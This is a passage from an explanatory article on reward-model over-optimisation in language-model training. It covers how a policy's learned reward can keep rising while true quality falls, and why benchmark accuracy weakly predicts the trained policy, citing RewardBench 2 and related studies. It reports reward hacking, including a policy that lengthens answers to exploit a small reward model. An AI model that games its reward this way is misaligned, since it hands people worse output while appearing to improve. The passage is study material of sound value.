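| λ = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while true quality improves at first and then falls below its starting level, which is called over-optimisation. Early on, the policy mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones, and the reward model ranks these correctly. Later it replaces good responses with the bad one, which the reward model wrongly scores higher.

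Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this pattern widely known with experiments published in 2023. Having people measure true quality throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarises their finding that over-optimisation persisted, though larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

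An imperfect reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score makes all the scores wrong but changes no ranking. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing among sampled responses, where true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors in the reward.

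Periodic or online training can correct some of these errors, because people would see the bad response more often and could mark it down. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that each round of retraining slows over-optimisation less than the last.

### Does test accuracy predict the trained policy?

Benchmarks let developers compare reward models without training a language model with each one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Newer benchmarks have harder questions, but accuracy on them is still a weak guide to policy quality.

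*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and never released before. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The prompts cover subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The best reward model averaged 84%, but scored only 66% on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

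In best-of-16 sampling, a language model writes 16 responses and a reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models used this way, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven other tests. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can guide the choice of a reward model for best-of-16 sampling.

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning, which they tried with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models, and some of the top scorers barely helped. The largest drop occurred when the reward model and the language model were built from different starting models. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of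 using the high-scoring model itself.

Part of the explanation may be that best-of-16 sampling can only choose from responses the original language model already writes. Reinforcement learning can move much further from those responses and find errors that the benchmark doesn't cover.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the language model was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. The main experiments used another reward model in place of the true reward, but the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the results.

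They also explain why some errors do no harm or even help. In policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, the push towards a response depends on how far its reward exceeds the average, multiplied by its current probability. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a fairly good one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The initial push towards the fairly good response is about 90 times as strong, and the model can then settle on that response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the fairly good response at −1 would be less accurate but could lead the language model to the excellent response sooner.

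Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected responses still score below the average for the language model's own responses, because training is unlikely to make such responses more common. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation never reached 0.4.

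A language model can also learn very slowly from a highly accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model writes. If all the scores lie between 0.500 and 0.501, the reward model can rank the responses perfectly, but each training step moves the language model only slightly towards the better ones. The spread of scores depends on which responses the language model writes, so the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

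Other recent experiments support this caution:

- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with two judges that had similar benchmark accuracy. The learned reward rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that benchmark scores were broadly useful but that a higher score didn't always lead to a better model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer lengths much more stable.
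- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, reports a much higher correlation with the quality of the resulting policies than other benchmarks, including after reinforcement learning.

A more specific benchmark may therefore predict results better, but a developer still needs to test the trained policy. Testing is expensive, and Skalse and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the reward or from the training. Saving several versions of the policy during training would help to distinguish these causes. If people prefer an earlier version to a later one with a higher learned reward, the optimiser worked and the reward is wrong. If the learned reward never rose, the training failed, and the result is little evidence about the reward.
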